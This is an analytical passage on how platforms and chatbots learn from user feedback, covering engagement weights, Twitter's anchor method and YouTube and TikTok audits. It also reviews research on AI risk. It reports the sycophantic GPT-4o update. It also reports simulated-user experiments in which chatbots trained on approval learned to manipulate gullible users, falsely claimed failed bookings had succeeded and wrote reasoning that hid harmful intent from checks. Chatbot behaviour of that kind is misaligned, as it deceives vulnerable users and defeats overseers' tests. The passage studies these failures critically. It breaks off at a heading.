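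After the weight fell to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. But Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to two likes at the same time, and around then it stopped counting one-character comments, which had each counted as 15 likes. People had been posting a single full stop to push posts up the feed. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

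Facebook's scores also had the heavy tail that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about. A typical post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook often penalized a suspected bad post by halving its score, which would still leave a post with a billion points at the top of the feed.

### Twitter's anchor

Facebook's engineers chose their weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose estimating from data how strongly each behaviour indicates that a user values an item. They applied their method to millions of Twitter users' responses to notifications, such as an alert that somebody has tweeted after a long silence. (Milli later led the comparison of Twitter's engagement and chronological feeds. Belli worked at Twitter, and Hardt was its paid consultant.)

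The method starts with a latent variable, V, which nobody observes directly. V is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise. The aim is to calculate the probability that V is 1 from everything the user did, such as opening the notification, replying, or lingering on the tweet for more than six seconds.

Behaviour alone isn't enough to infer V, so Milli and colleagues had to assume a link between V and at least one behaviour, which they call the anchor. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed users never press it on a notification they value. They considered favourites instead, but people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

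In the simplest version, suppose that Twitter sends 100,000 notifications and that users value half of them. Users press the button on 1,000 notifications, and they had replied to 20 of these, or 2%. The anchor assumption implies that users valued none of the 1,000. If these are typical of all 50,000 unvalued notifications, then users replied to 2% of those too, which makes 1,000 replies. If there were 5,000 replies altogether, the other 4,000 must have gone to notifications that users valued. A reply therefore indicates an 80% chance of value. In general,

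P(valued, given a behaviour) = 1 − P(not valued) × P(behaviour, given the button)/P(behaviour)

which here is 1 − 0.5 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.8. With enough data, a rarely used button can therefore help to interpret behaviours that are far more common. The assumption that users value half of all notifications is only a convenient starting point. In this simple version, changing it would alter the probabilities but not the order of the behaviours.

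On real data, the simple version produced impossible results, including a probability of −1.19 for clicks. By the formula, this means users who pressed the button had clicked about 4.4 times as often as users in general. They were probably clicking to find out what the tweet was before rejecting it, so the notifications they rejected weren't typical of all those that users didn't value.

Milli and colleagues then told the model which behaviours require others, since nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it. Most behaviours still seemed to lower the chance of value. The estimates became sensible only when the model also allowed for people clicking or opening before they press the button:

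| Behaviour | Simple version | With required steps | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off notifications | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicking | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | −0.53 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Retweeting | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The final version needs an estimate of how often people click on notifications they don't value. To get one, Milli and colleagues compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, and assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users click on 5% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones. If they click on 5% of the notifications they don't value, they must click on 15% of those they do value for the chosen ones to average 10%. A click on a chosen notification then indicates a 75% chance that the user valued it.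 But if the algorithm had learned to choose misleading notifications, these would also get more clicks, and the method would wrongly count the extra clicks as evidence of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend using the estimate with care.

The anchor could also be wrong. Someone may enjoy a friend's tweets and still press "See less often" because her phone buzzes too much. More seriously, people who press the button may differ from equally annoyed people who don't. If angry users mostly argue and rarely press it, the method will count their replies as approval. The final version gives replies a 93% chance of indicating value, although the paper mentions angry replies as a reason to distrust engagement.

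The method captures differences that fixed weights would miss. Spending a long time in the app indicates a 91% chance that the user valued the notification if she opened it from her phone's home screen, but only 64% if she was already in the app. Milli and colleagues offer such plausible results as evidence that the method works. They suggest comparing its estimates with survey answers and checking whether users complain or leave when a company ranks content by those estimates, but they report neither test.

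### Do "not interested" buttons work?

A button like "See less often" is more useful as a signal if people know about it and have a reason to press it. The studies disagree about how much such buttons change recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* used simulated users that each watched 40 videos on one topic and then tried to remove the topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of these recommendations from the homepage, more than any other method. No method had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

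Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a 2022 experiment in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Each press secretly sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, which the researchers had assigned at random. The researchers then measured how well each signal prevented recommendations of similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of them, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

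The studies' results probably differ so much because the simulated users pressed the button repeatedly and did little else. Real people press it occasionally and keep watching, perhaps including videos like the one they rejected. The 88% suggests what a very persistent user could achieve, and Mozilla's 11% is probably closer to most people's experience. But Mozilla campaigns for better controls, and its results depend on what it counts as similar. In *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Bonggolto quotes YouTube's objection that Mozilla didn't "take into account how our systems actually work". Still, after one volunteer removed a video about the medical effects of eating cookie dough, YouTube recommended dozens of similar videos over the next three months.

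In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on TikTok when somebody changes their mind twice. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 videos, and then watching every video on that topic among the next 200 that TikTok offered. By then, betting videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the betting accounts, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with identical histories differently.

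In a first test with cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos found that they made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", which wasn't detectably different from the share for an untrained account. The last group watched each video before rejecting it, so TikTok evidently gave the button more weight than the viewing time. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of fifteen later runs across all three topics.

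Some accounts then went back to watching the topic. Those that had only skipped videos saw a significant rebound in 11 of the 15 runs, compared with 5 for those that had used the button. Rebounds were less common for betting, occurring in two of five runs after skipping and one of five after using the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. For cooking, it's what a good recommender should do, since people's interests return. A gambler trying to stop might want TikTok to remember his earlier request and ignore his later behaviour, but the software has only his viewing record for judging whether he is trying to stop or his interest has returned.

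These accounts watched every relevant video after relapsing, so the results don't show what a single lapse would do. TikTok also puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many people may never find it. Audits like this can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. It also used data that TikTok had to disclose under European privacy law, and found that the recommender may ignore some explicit actions by test accounts.

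### GPT-4o and the thumbs up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened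 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to these impressions and released the model.

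The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, along with choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns. The update had trained the model to earn thumbs up, so if the model had learned to do that by flattering people, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test results. The expert testers were useful because they judged the answers by a different standard, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

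By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including sycophancy, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
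- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Training gives heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The first two address the failure most directly. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but they are self-selected, and people who enjoy trying new chatbots might like flattery as much as anyone. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs up only if people come to regret the advice, which they won't do if they never connect it with the harm.

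OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its accounts don't establish how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also calls its explanation an early assessment. Simulated training is better suited to measuring the ratings' effect because researchers can vary them alone.

### Signals in use in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have continued to add surveys and buttons while still using engagement signals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts survey answers about short videos, to supplement likes and viewing time. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta shows the survey to people at random while they scroll and asks "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers.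 Meta says the model surfaces more high-quality niche videos and increases engagement, retention and satisfaction. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook also added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025.

Meta's survey question is a reasonable way to find a knitting video for someone who knits, but a video can match someone's interests without being valuable to them. The woman with an eating disorder could truthfully say that fasting videos match her interests very well, and her answer would then strengthen the recommendations already based on her clicks.

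According to YouTube's help page, its recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted YouTube's Beaupré saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Clicks and viewing time remain important.

X has published more detail. It released ranking code on 20 January 2026 and said it would update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The software predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in various ways, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. Facebook's 2018 points system had the same basic design, but X uses a much more powerful model to make the predictions. The weights therefore still matter a great deal, and X can change them at any time. Twitter had already changed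 its published weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute commentary on the 2023 formula appeared.

### What the companies' records leave out

Companies choose which results to publish. YouTube's account includes a demotion that increased viewing time, and Meta's describes a survey model that improved every measure it mentions. Either company may also have tried changes that made users happier but lost it money, and it would have less reason to write about those. Leaks lean toward bad news, because employees write memos about problems more often than about successes, and journalists look for the most alarming ones. The Facebook documents are therefore most convincing where they report good news, such as that posts from close friends became more meaningful to users.

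It's also hard to separate the effects of a change of signal from those of other events at the time. Hagey and Horwitz cite research that found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its ranking during this period, but Spain's constitutional crisis may also have contributed to the increase.

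A company can measure the effects of a change by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get the change. Facebook did something similar when it turned off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts. When YouTube changed its ranking in 2012, it could have kept some viewers on the old one and asked both groups a year later whether they were glad they had spent that time watching.

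The largest platforms could even use holdouts to study rare harms. Detecting the small rise in eating-disorder relapses described earlier would take 78,000 people, a tiny fraction of Facebook's nearly three billion users. But Facebook would also need to find out who had relapsed, and it couldn't learn that from its points or its surveys about feed quality.

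## Tests with simulated users and constructed profiles

To find out whether training a chatbot on user approval endangers vulnerable people, a company would have to expose some of them to the danger. Researchers can avoid this by simulating the users, usually by instructing a language model to respond as a particular kind of person. They can also give a simulated user a diagnosis, information that a platform's data often lack. But they have to decide in advance how such a person behaves, and their results depend on those decisions.

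### Software that changes its users

Some earlier simulations model recommender systems that influence the people who supply their feedback. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 20% of celebrity gossip, but after being shown ten gossip videos she would like them enough to click on 70% of later ones. Over 100 recommendations, gardening videos would get 50 clicks. Gossip videos would get 65, with 2 from the first ten and 63 from the other ninety. Software that maximises total clicks can therefore get more of them by changing her tastes, while software that maximises only the chance of the next click would never show her any gossip.

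Carroll and others (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) demonstrated incentives of this kind in recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in chatbots. Their chatbot didn't have to plan far ahead or change anyone's tastes, because conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and many of the simulated users already wanted something harmful.

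### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, simulated users chatted with the model and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model to make approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and used the updated model in the next round. They continued until approval stopped rising. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it needs only ratings of single answers, not comparisons between two.

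Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played most of the users, but the researchers found it too unrealistic when the advice concerned risky actions, so they used GPT-4o-mini to produce the feedback in those cases.

| Setting | What tends to earn a thumbs up | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
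| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Anything but an admission of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with any view, however extreme |

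Before training, the chatbot tended to agree with people's political views and sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions, but its behaviour was otherwise almost entirely acceptable. Harmful answers became common within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because the training method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the chatbot's answers.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for the booking tool, since no user can see that it has failed, but much less so for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice to encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and others who don't. The background information implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.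 Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on approval can favour a chatbot that gives harmful answers only to gameable users. Suppose that these users make up 2% of the total and approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of good ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%. Giving everybody good answers earns approval 79% of the time. Giving harmful answers to the gameable users and good answers to the rest raises this to 80.2%, which a company watching the overall figure would see as a small improvement.

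But the chatbot has to identify the right people, because with these numbers, giving a group harmful answers earns more approval only if over 54% of the group is gameable. This is the threshold rule for recommending the fasting plan, with approval in place of benefit. Even the good cue from the fasting example would fail here, because only a quarter of the people it flags are vulnerable. The simulated users' backgrounds probably gave much clearer cues. The chatbot still targeted users when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other differences, but real people may reveal less about how they will respond.

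### Why tests and filters missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Many scored about the same as before training, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, there was no difference. This makes sense, because the chatbot behaved badly only when a conversation contained signs of a gameable user, and general test questions don't contain them.

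Adding safety examples to the training data only slightly reduced the number of harmful answers the chatbot gave in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. But the chatbot did better on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and removed these from the training data. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned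 harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

When Williams and colleagues had a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Developers who check such reasoning for bad intentions would therefore rarely find any. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

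### How much the 2% result establishes

No real users took part. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public would be expensive and could be unethical. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because taking a risk there always leads to a pleasant experience. Their main defence is that the feedback needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but we can't learn from the simulation whether that minority is 2% of users or 0.02%, or how often those users press the thumbs-up button.

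Real feedback is also much sparser. Meta's users gave hearts to roughly 0.1% of answers. If vulnerable people send 2% of messages and rate answers at that rate, a million messages would produce only 20 ratings from them. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion messages a day, which would produce about 50,000 such ratings. A large service could therefore collect enough ratings to learn a pattern like this, though noise might still hide it.

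Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved more harmfully after the same training. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those people use now. A stronger model might recognise vulnerable people from subtler signs, but better safety training might also be harder to undo. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve, although their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable and didn't make the chatbot noticeably worse.

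Some evidence from real people is consistent with this. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led chatbots to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update may be an example from a widely used product. Neither case shows that a chatbot learned to single out vulnerable people.

### Does a chatbot adapt to the person asking?

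A chatbot that can recognise vulnerable people could also protect them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with U-SafeBench, a set of questions that pairs requests that are harmless from most people with profiles of people for whom the answer could be dangerous. For example, most people who ask how long a person can go without eating are just curious, but the answer could harm somebody with anorexia.

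U-SafeBench has 1,507 risky requests and 157 profiles, mostly of people with medical conditions or criminal records. Another 429 requests come with the profile of a healthy person with no criminal record. Each system receives the profile and the request together, and should refuse the risky requests and fulfil the others.

| System | Refusals when the person is at risk | Refusals when the person is healthy |
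|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 systems | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering in two steps | 83.5% | 25.4% |

The two averages are almost equal, which suggests that many of the systems hardly used the profile. The comparison is rough because the risky and harmless sets may contain different mixtures of requests. Three of the 18 systems were classifiers built to detect harmful content, and these did particularly badly. The other 15 refused 21.3% of risky requests on average.

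The systems refused 43.1% of risky requests for information but only 9.9% of risky requests for an action, such as ordering beer for a pregnant woman. The difference is worrying because an order has consequences even if the user never reads the chatbot's reply.

In the two-step method, the model first writes down what it should avoid telling the user or doing for them, then answers with those guidelines in its context. This raised the average for the 15 chatbots only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and some small models got worse. The method worked much better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also refused fewer harmless requests. Stronger models may therefore benefit more from being prompted to think about the user, but newer models would need to be tested separately.

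U-SafeBench counts only a refusal as safe, which is too strict. A pregnant woman buying beer may want it for her guests, and a chatbot could ask her instead of refusing. Someone with anorexia who asks how long people survive without food might be better off with a sympathetic reply and an offer of help than with a bare refusal. The researchers also limited answers to 100 tokens, about 75 words, so a warning at the end of a long answer would have been cut off. The scores are better evidence that chatbots ignore profiles than of how often their answers would hurt someone.

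### Ordinary advice for vulnerable people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the advice that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about health and money. The researchers asked the models six questions on each of eight themes, without giving any personal details. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, and the researchers selected nine for each theme. Another model, o3, then rated the advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for the person in each profile.

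o3 rated the same advice about 5 (safe) without a profile and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with the profile of a highly vulnerable person. Ratings for people of medium vulnerability fell by about one point for health advice but hardly changed for financial advice. Ratings for people of low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots.

Some fall in the ratings was almost inevitable, because the scale combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and both are usually greater for someone with large debts or a chronic illness. The ratings still show how a company can overlook a risk by testing advice only for a generic user.

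Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether people could fix the problem by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new answers. With these details, the rating of the advice to highly vulnerable people improved from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating that o3 gave without seeing the full profile.

The choice of details made no significant difference. For each theme, ten professionals ranked 14 kinds of personal information by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked the same 14 by how likely they would be to mention them. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 items for health and 3.75 for finance. People seem willing to mention what matters, but they were ranking a list that the researchers had given them. Someone typing a quick question might not think of her medication.

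The remaining gap is hard to interpret because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. It is also unclear whether any written advice could earn a 5 for someone with several serious problems. To test this, a professional could read the full profile and write advice for that person, which o3 could then rate in the same way.

### When memory makes a request look innocent

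Information about a person can also make a chatbot less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that store facts from conversations and retrieve them later. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, uses requests that a chatbot should refuse from anyone, unlike U-SafeBench, whose requests are harmless from most people. PS-Bench compares a chatbot without memories to one that retrieves three memories from a fictional person's innocent conversations.

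The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, averaged over ten fictional people and eight kinds of harm. The ranges cover five memory systems.

| Model | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues describe these as increases of 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the rate without memories. In absolute terms, the rates rose by between 4 and 22 percentage points. The rate changed far more in some categories. Without memories, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of requests about self-harm, compared with between 20% and 40% with them.

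The researchers call their explanation "intent legitimation". A chatbot that remembers that someone likes hiking may read a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires. To test this, they added conversations about one theme, such as loneliness or money troubles, to a person's history. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. If the extra text had simply distracted the chatbot, harmful answers should have increased across a wider range of requests.

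Rewording the requests to fit each character's life made little difference without memories but led to many more harmful answers with them. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the chatbot for emotional support. It was small for Evan, whose conversations were mostly about daily routines. Results from ten invented characters can't show which real people are at greatest risk, but it is a bad sign that the character who depended most on the chatbot was the least protected.

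Guo and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the chatbot checks for memories that might make a harmful request seem acceptable, then gets a reminder not to use them that way. With one memory system, this cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%. The rate without memories was 23.1%, so the reminder probably made the chatbot more cautious in general, besides counteracting the memories. With another memory system, the remedy also made the chatbot noticeably worse at answering questions about past conversations.

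These results are compatible with those from U-SafeBench. A chatbot may ignore a fact that should make it cautious and still accept one that provides an innocent explanation. If it remembers that the woman with an eating disorder is training for a race, it might treat her questions about fasting as questions about sports nutrition.

### Screening videos for one person

*SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) also uses constructed profiles, in this case to test software that checks whether a video is suitable for a particular person before showing it. The software starts with a profile, which might record that a retired mechanic with dementia loves old cars but finds sudden noises distressing. When he asks for a video about cars, it finds three to five candidates and writes questions about them, such as whether they feature loud engines. It then checks the videos one at a time, analysing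 the pictures and sound in the first five minutes of each, and shows him the first that passes.

The researchers tested SafeScreen with 90 requests from 30 invented dementia patients. They report that its choices differed from YouTube's top search result in 80% to 93% of cases and treat this as evidence that it puts safety before engagement. But when SafeScreen approved the first video it checked, and so had rejected nothing, its choice still differed from YouTube's top result 79% of the time. Most of the difference must therefore come from how it searches for candidates. A difference also isn't evidence of safety, since YouTube's top result may have been suitable.

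A language model gave SafeScreen's decisions average scores of 4.26 to 4.42 out of 5 for checking the relevant risks, reaching sensible conclusions and relying on evidence from the video. Two researchers with knowledge of dementia care rated 18 of the cases, with averages between 3.5 and 4.5. These ratings are reasonable checks of how the software reaches decisions, but they don't measure how many approved videos contained something distressing. Someone would have to watch each approved video in full and check it against the profile, because the software would miss a siren in the sixth minute.

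### Weighing content by vulnerability

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, which adjusts an ordinary recommender's scores when a user may be suicidal. The formula is

adjusted score = relevance − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ

where v is the user's vulnerability from 0 to 1, ρ is how risky the item is, and τ is how likely it is to comfort the user. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus, and any score below zero becomes zero.

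Suppose that a bleak thriller has a relevance of 0.8, a risk of 0.8 and a comfort value of 0.2, while a comedy has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. The researchers set the weights on risk and comfort to 0.2 each. For a user with no vulnerability (v = 0), the thriller ranks first, by 0.8 to 0.7. For a user in extreme crisis (v = 1), the thriller's score falls to 0.68 and the comedy's rises to 0.80. The comedy overtakes the thriller when v passes about 0.45.

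The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. A language model assigned each film risk and comfort values based on its synopsis. *Toy Story* counted as therapeutic and the thriller *Copycat* as harmful. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers chose the vulnerability values themselves rather than trying to detect anyone's state of mind.

As vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, and the share of therapeutic ones rose from 53% to 97%. A standard measure of how well the ranking matched people's ratings fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a drop of nearly a third, though the paper calls it slight. The harmful share had already reached zero at a vulnerability of 0.56, so stronger adjustments after that point made the ranking less accurate without removing any more harmful films.

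The test shows that the formula can reorder a list as intended, but it couldn't have shown much about harm, because the same labels determined both the ranking and the count of harmful films. A strong enough penalty was almost certain to bring that count to zero. Nobody knows whether avoiding *Copycat* would help someone in crisis, or whether a feed full of cheerful comedies might make that person feel worse.

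The test also assumes that users don't react to the changed recommendations. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Chee and others, which found that fixed penalties on harmful content can fail, or increase harm over time, when people's preferences change. RankAid's penalty varies with vulnerability, but the simulation keeps preferences fixed, so it can't show whether varying the penalty avoids this problem.

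### Asking a language model to reorder the feed

In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) use one standard of harm for everyone. They show a language model two items at a time and ask which is more harmful, or whether both are harmless. An item gains a point each time the model picks it as the more harmful of a pair, and items with more points move down the feed. This avoids training a new classifier for each danger, but it takes a lot of computing because a feed of 20 items contains 190 pairs.

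The researchers built artificial feeds of 20 items, mainly from YouTube videos that people had already labelled for misinformation, clickbait, physical danger and other harms. They scored each feed from 0 (all harmful videos first) to 1 (all harmful videos last), giving the top positions the most weight. Reordering the feeds with GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the score from about 0.87 to 0.95 when 10% of the videos were harmful, and from about 0.49 to 0.74 when half were. The model did better on these feeds than two commercial moderation tools, although one of them was designed only to detect toxic language.

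The results also depended on the model. Mistral-7B scored about 10% lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is impressive for such a small model, but Llama2-13B did worse than OpenAI's moderation tool. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo more examples of harmful videos didn't improve its rankings. Current models might do better than any of these.

Unlike the RankAid test, this one compared the model's judgments with existing labels, so it is better evidence that the software can identify harmful videos. It doesn't show how people would respond to the new order. They might scroll further to find the videos that moved down. A single standard of harm would also probably leave the fasting plan near the top, since most people can follow it safely. Oak and colleagues mention that recommendations can lead a teenager interested in fitness to content promoting eating disorders. To protect her from videos that are harmless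 to others, the model would need to know something about her.

### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

Simulations are better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that a protection works. If a filter fails against a few simple kinds of simulated user, a company has little reason to trust it with millions of real people, who will do things the researchers didn't anticipate. A filter that passes the test may still fail when people behave in those ways. A failure in the test can also be an artefact of the simulation, if the simulated users reward something that hardly any real person would.

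Much of this research also relies on language models at several stages. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, one model generated the users' situations, another usually simulated the users, and a third assessed most of the harmful behaviour. If these models all make the same error about how a person with an addiction talks, their outputs won't reveal it. Human checks help, but they have to cover the difficult judgments. The automated judge used by In and colleagues agreed with people on 92 of 100 answers, but it only had to decide whether the chatbot had refused, which is much easier than deciding whether advice is safe for someone with heart failure.

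Researchers could correct some of these errors with a small amount of expert work. For example, doctors could rate a random sample of the health advice that o3 had already rated, and the researchers could then correct o3's average rating using the method described earlier for delayed ratings. People who have recovered from an eating disorder could judge whether a simulated patient's reactions seem realistic, so that nobody who is currently ill has to read harmful advice.

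Companies could also check simulated users against the ratings that real users have given. If simulated users approve of most refusals and real users reject them, a chatbot trained on the simulation will learn to give refusals that real users dislike. Even if the two groups agree about recipes and travel plans, they may disagree about self-harm. Outside researchers rarely have the data for this check. Kempermann and colleagues suggest using conversations that people donate, and point out that European law could give approved researchers access to platform data if regulators classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

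Constructed profiles are least realistic in how clearly they describe the person. U-SafeBench gives the chatbot the user's diagnosis, and SafeScreen starts with a list of what upsets the patient. The woman with an eating disorder has never typed her diagnosis. A test closer to her situation would give a chatbot months of ordinary messages that never mention the illness, and count how often it recognised the risk and how often it wrongly flagged other users.

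## Audits, court records and cases of individual harm

Researchers can open accounts on a real recommender system, rather than simulate one, and see what it recommends, but they still have to invent the user. Court cases and regulators' investigations sometimes reveal what a platform recommended to a real person and what its staff knew at the time.

### What test accounts can show

To find out what TikTok recommends to people with a particular interest, an auditor can create an account and act as if she had that interest. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, watched every video about the interest to the end. The auditor then compares the account's feed with the feed of an account that showed no such interest. If the two accounts differ only in their viewing history, any difference between their feeds beyond chance comes from how the software responds to viewing. Real users differ in too many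 other ways to be compared like this.

Audits probably exaggerate how quickly a feed narrows, because test accounts behave more consistently than people do. Suppose viewers interested in sad videos finish 60% of the ones they see, and other viewers finish 40%. Each sad video a viewer finishes multiplies the odds that she is interested by 1.5, and each one she skips divides them by 1.5. A test account that finishes ten in a row multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An interested real viewer would typically finish six and skip four, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5², or 2.25. She would have to see about 50 sad videos to give the software as much evidence as the test account gave it in ten.

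Audits are also short, so a real feed may be narrower after months of use than any audit has found. The accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' audit were each shown a few hundred videos, and a heavy user can see that many in a day.

An audit can't show how many people watch the way the test account does, or how the videos affect them. Counting videos on a worrying topic is a poor measure of harm, because some of those videos may help. *Razkrili dokumente*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, cites a systematic review that found evidence that exposure to suicide can raise the risk for some vulnerable people (the Werther effect), and that stories of people who found help in a crisis can protect them (the Papageno effect).

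### The feature that TikTok withheld

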